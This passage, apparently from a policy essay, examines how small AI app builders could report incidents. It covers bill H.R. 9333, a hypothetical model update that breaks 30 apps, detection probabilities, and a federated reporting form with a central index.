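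The bill doesn't protect reporters from lawsuits, guarantee confidentiality or oblige model providers to reply. Its sponsors also seem to have been thinking of larger companies. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a programme through which AI developers disclose vulnerabilities "in their models". But the bill doesn't limit reporting to model owners, so NIST could design a form for builders as well.

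Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. H.R. 9333 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A similar bill, which would have required a report on setting up an incident database, cleared the same committee in September 2024 but never became law.

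### Should governments start with security?

McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333 but advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as an attacker tricking an agent into revealing passwords. Governments have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that they benefit too. A public record of harm is more contentious because injured people can use it in court. McGregor says the American consumer safety agency had to fight for its power to collect and publish data on dangerous products, and that companies still contest it. He would add other kinds of incidents once governments have the staff and experience.

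This is probably the easiest system to get through a legislature, but it would miss much of what goes wrong in small products, such as the failures at PocketOS and in Cursor's support bot, which involved no attack. It might also be hard to widen beyond security. McGregor himself warns that security specialists and people who work on general safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one group's rules on the other slows adoption. Wei and Heim add that a company can often patch a security hole, while unsafe behaviour in a model occurs with some probability and is harder to remove.

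H.R. 9333 avoids part of this problem because its flaw database would cover both safety and security from the start. If Congress accepts only a security database, the reporting form should at least record the model, version and permissions so that it can later be used for other incidents.

Gailmard and colleagues instead base the reporting duty on the type of company. They would require reports from the core developers of AI models and accept voluntary ones from users and from firms that integrate a model into a product, a group that includes most builders. The duty would start with severe events and expand as the agency gained experience. In return for reporting, companies could receive combined industry data or technical support. A small builder might value the data more than a waiver of penalties it was unlikely to face, because it would learn whether other products had the same fault.

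That proposal fits the split in technical knowledge, but builders' reports would still be voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that a collector can learn little about risk from a count of reports without knowing how widely people use the model. Usually only the model provider knows this.

### One fault in 30 apps

Suppose a model provider updates its model, and the new version tends to agree with any cancellation deadline a customer mentions. Thirty small apps built on it start giving wrong answers. Twenty serve shops, six serve clinics and four serve travel firms. Some customers lose money, but nobody is injured and no reporting law applies.

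People notice the problem in only 10 of the apps and send 14 reports. Four of the apps are reported twice, to different collectors.

| Collector | What it receives | What it would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 7 support tickets | A possible fault in the new version, if the same employee reads several tickets |
| NIST, with a voluntary database | 3 reports | A possible link, if all three name the model version |
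| Health sector body | 2 reports from clinics | A problem with appointment software |
| Independent database | 2 public accounts | Two related incidents, or one if an editor rejects the other |
| OECD | 1 news story about one of those accounts | A single company's mistake |
| Regulator | Nothing | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing, unless the provider raises it | Nothing |

The provider has by far the best chance of finding all 30. It can take a failing conversation from one ticket, run it on the old and new versions, and search its logs for similar answers. The search will miss conversations the provider has already deleted and apps whose contracts prevent it from keeping logs, but the provider could still warn every customer who uses the new version. The others in the table couldn't do this, and they couldn't easily tell if the provider chose not to.

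If the collectors shared their reports, they would still know of only 10 of the 30 affected apps. But those 10 are in three industries, which would make the clinics' appointment software a much less likely cause.

Sharing reports between collectors matters most when few builders report. Suppose each of the 30 builders independently has a 5% chance of reporting, and a collector needs at least two reports to suspect a shared fault. A single collector would have about a 45% chance of receiving enough reports. If each report went at random to one of four collectors that didn't share them, the chance that at least one collector received enough would fall to about 20%.

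With a 20% chance of reporting, the figures would be about 99% for a single collector and 92% for four separate ones. Persuading more builders to report would therefore help more than merging the collections. Two reports is also an optimistic threshold, because staff would still have to recognise that both described the same fault.

### One short form and several doors

Dixon and Frase argued in 2024 for a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim describe their scheme as "federated", meaning that government, industry and nonprofits use one reporting standard across their separate systems. A version for small builders could work like this:

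1. The builder fills in one short form with the dates, the model and version, what the system did, who was affected and what remains unknown.
2. It sends the form to whichever collector it trusts, such as the model provider, a health body or a nonprofit.
3. That collector gives the incident a random number, which the builder quotes in any later report to anyone else.
4. The collector sends a copy without the builder's name to a central index.
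5. Staff at the index merge reports with the same number. They then look for different incidents with the same model and similar behaviour, and give those a second number for the shared fault.
6. The index alerts the model provider and publishes the number of affected products and the date of the provider's reply.

In the example, the 14 reports would become 10 incidents linked to one fault. Both numbers are necessary because the index might otherwise count 14 affected products or list the 10 incidents as unrelated mistakes.

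Staff can't use the first number to find every duplicate, because a customer or journalist who reports the same event won't have that number. They would have to compare dates, model versions and descriptions, and would sometimes merge two separate incidents by mistake. They should keep the details from each duplicate. A customer may know how much money the wrong answer cost, for example, while the builder knows which instructions the chatbot had.

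Having more places to report can also mean more paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim warn that such fragmentation makes the data hard to combine. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center instead accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passes each to the right agency. A builder who doesn't know whom to trust would probably prefer a single contact point, so the index should also have its own public form.

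Each collector would also have to explain in advance what it passes to regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can unexpectedly trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an obvious interest in that argument, but a two-person company with no lawyer would probably share less too. The index could accept voluntary reports without forwarding names, and the builder would still be responsible for any legally required notice to a regulator.

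NIST or a university it funds would be a better host for the index than a regulator or a model provider, because neither NIST nor the university could fine the builder or close its account. H.R. 9333 would allow either of them to run the flaw database. Model providers should still receive reports directly, because they can act on them fastest. An outside index would make it harder for a provider to ignore a fault that ten builders had reported, but it couldn't force the provider to investigate. For an unusual product, the public entry might have to describe only the model's behaviour, because the product's purpose could identify the builder.
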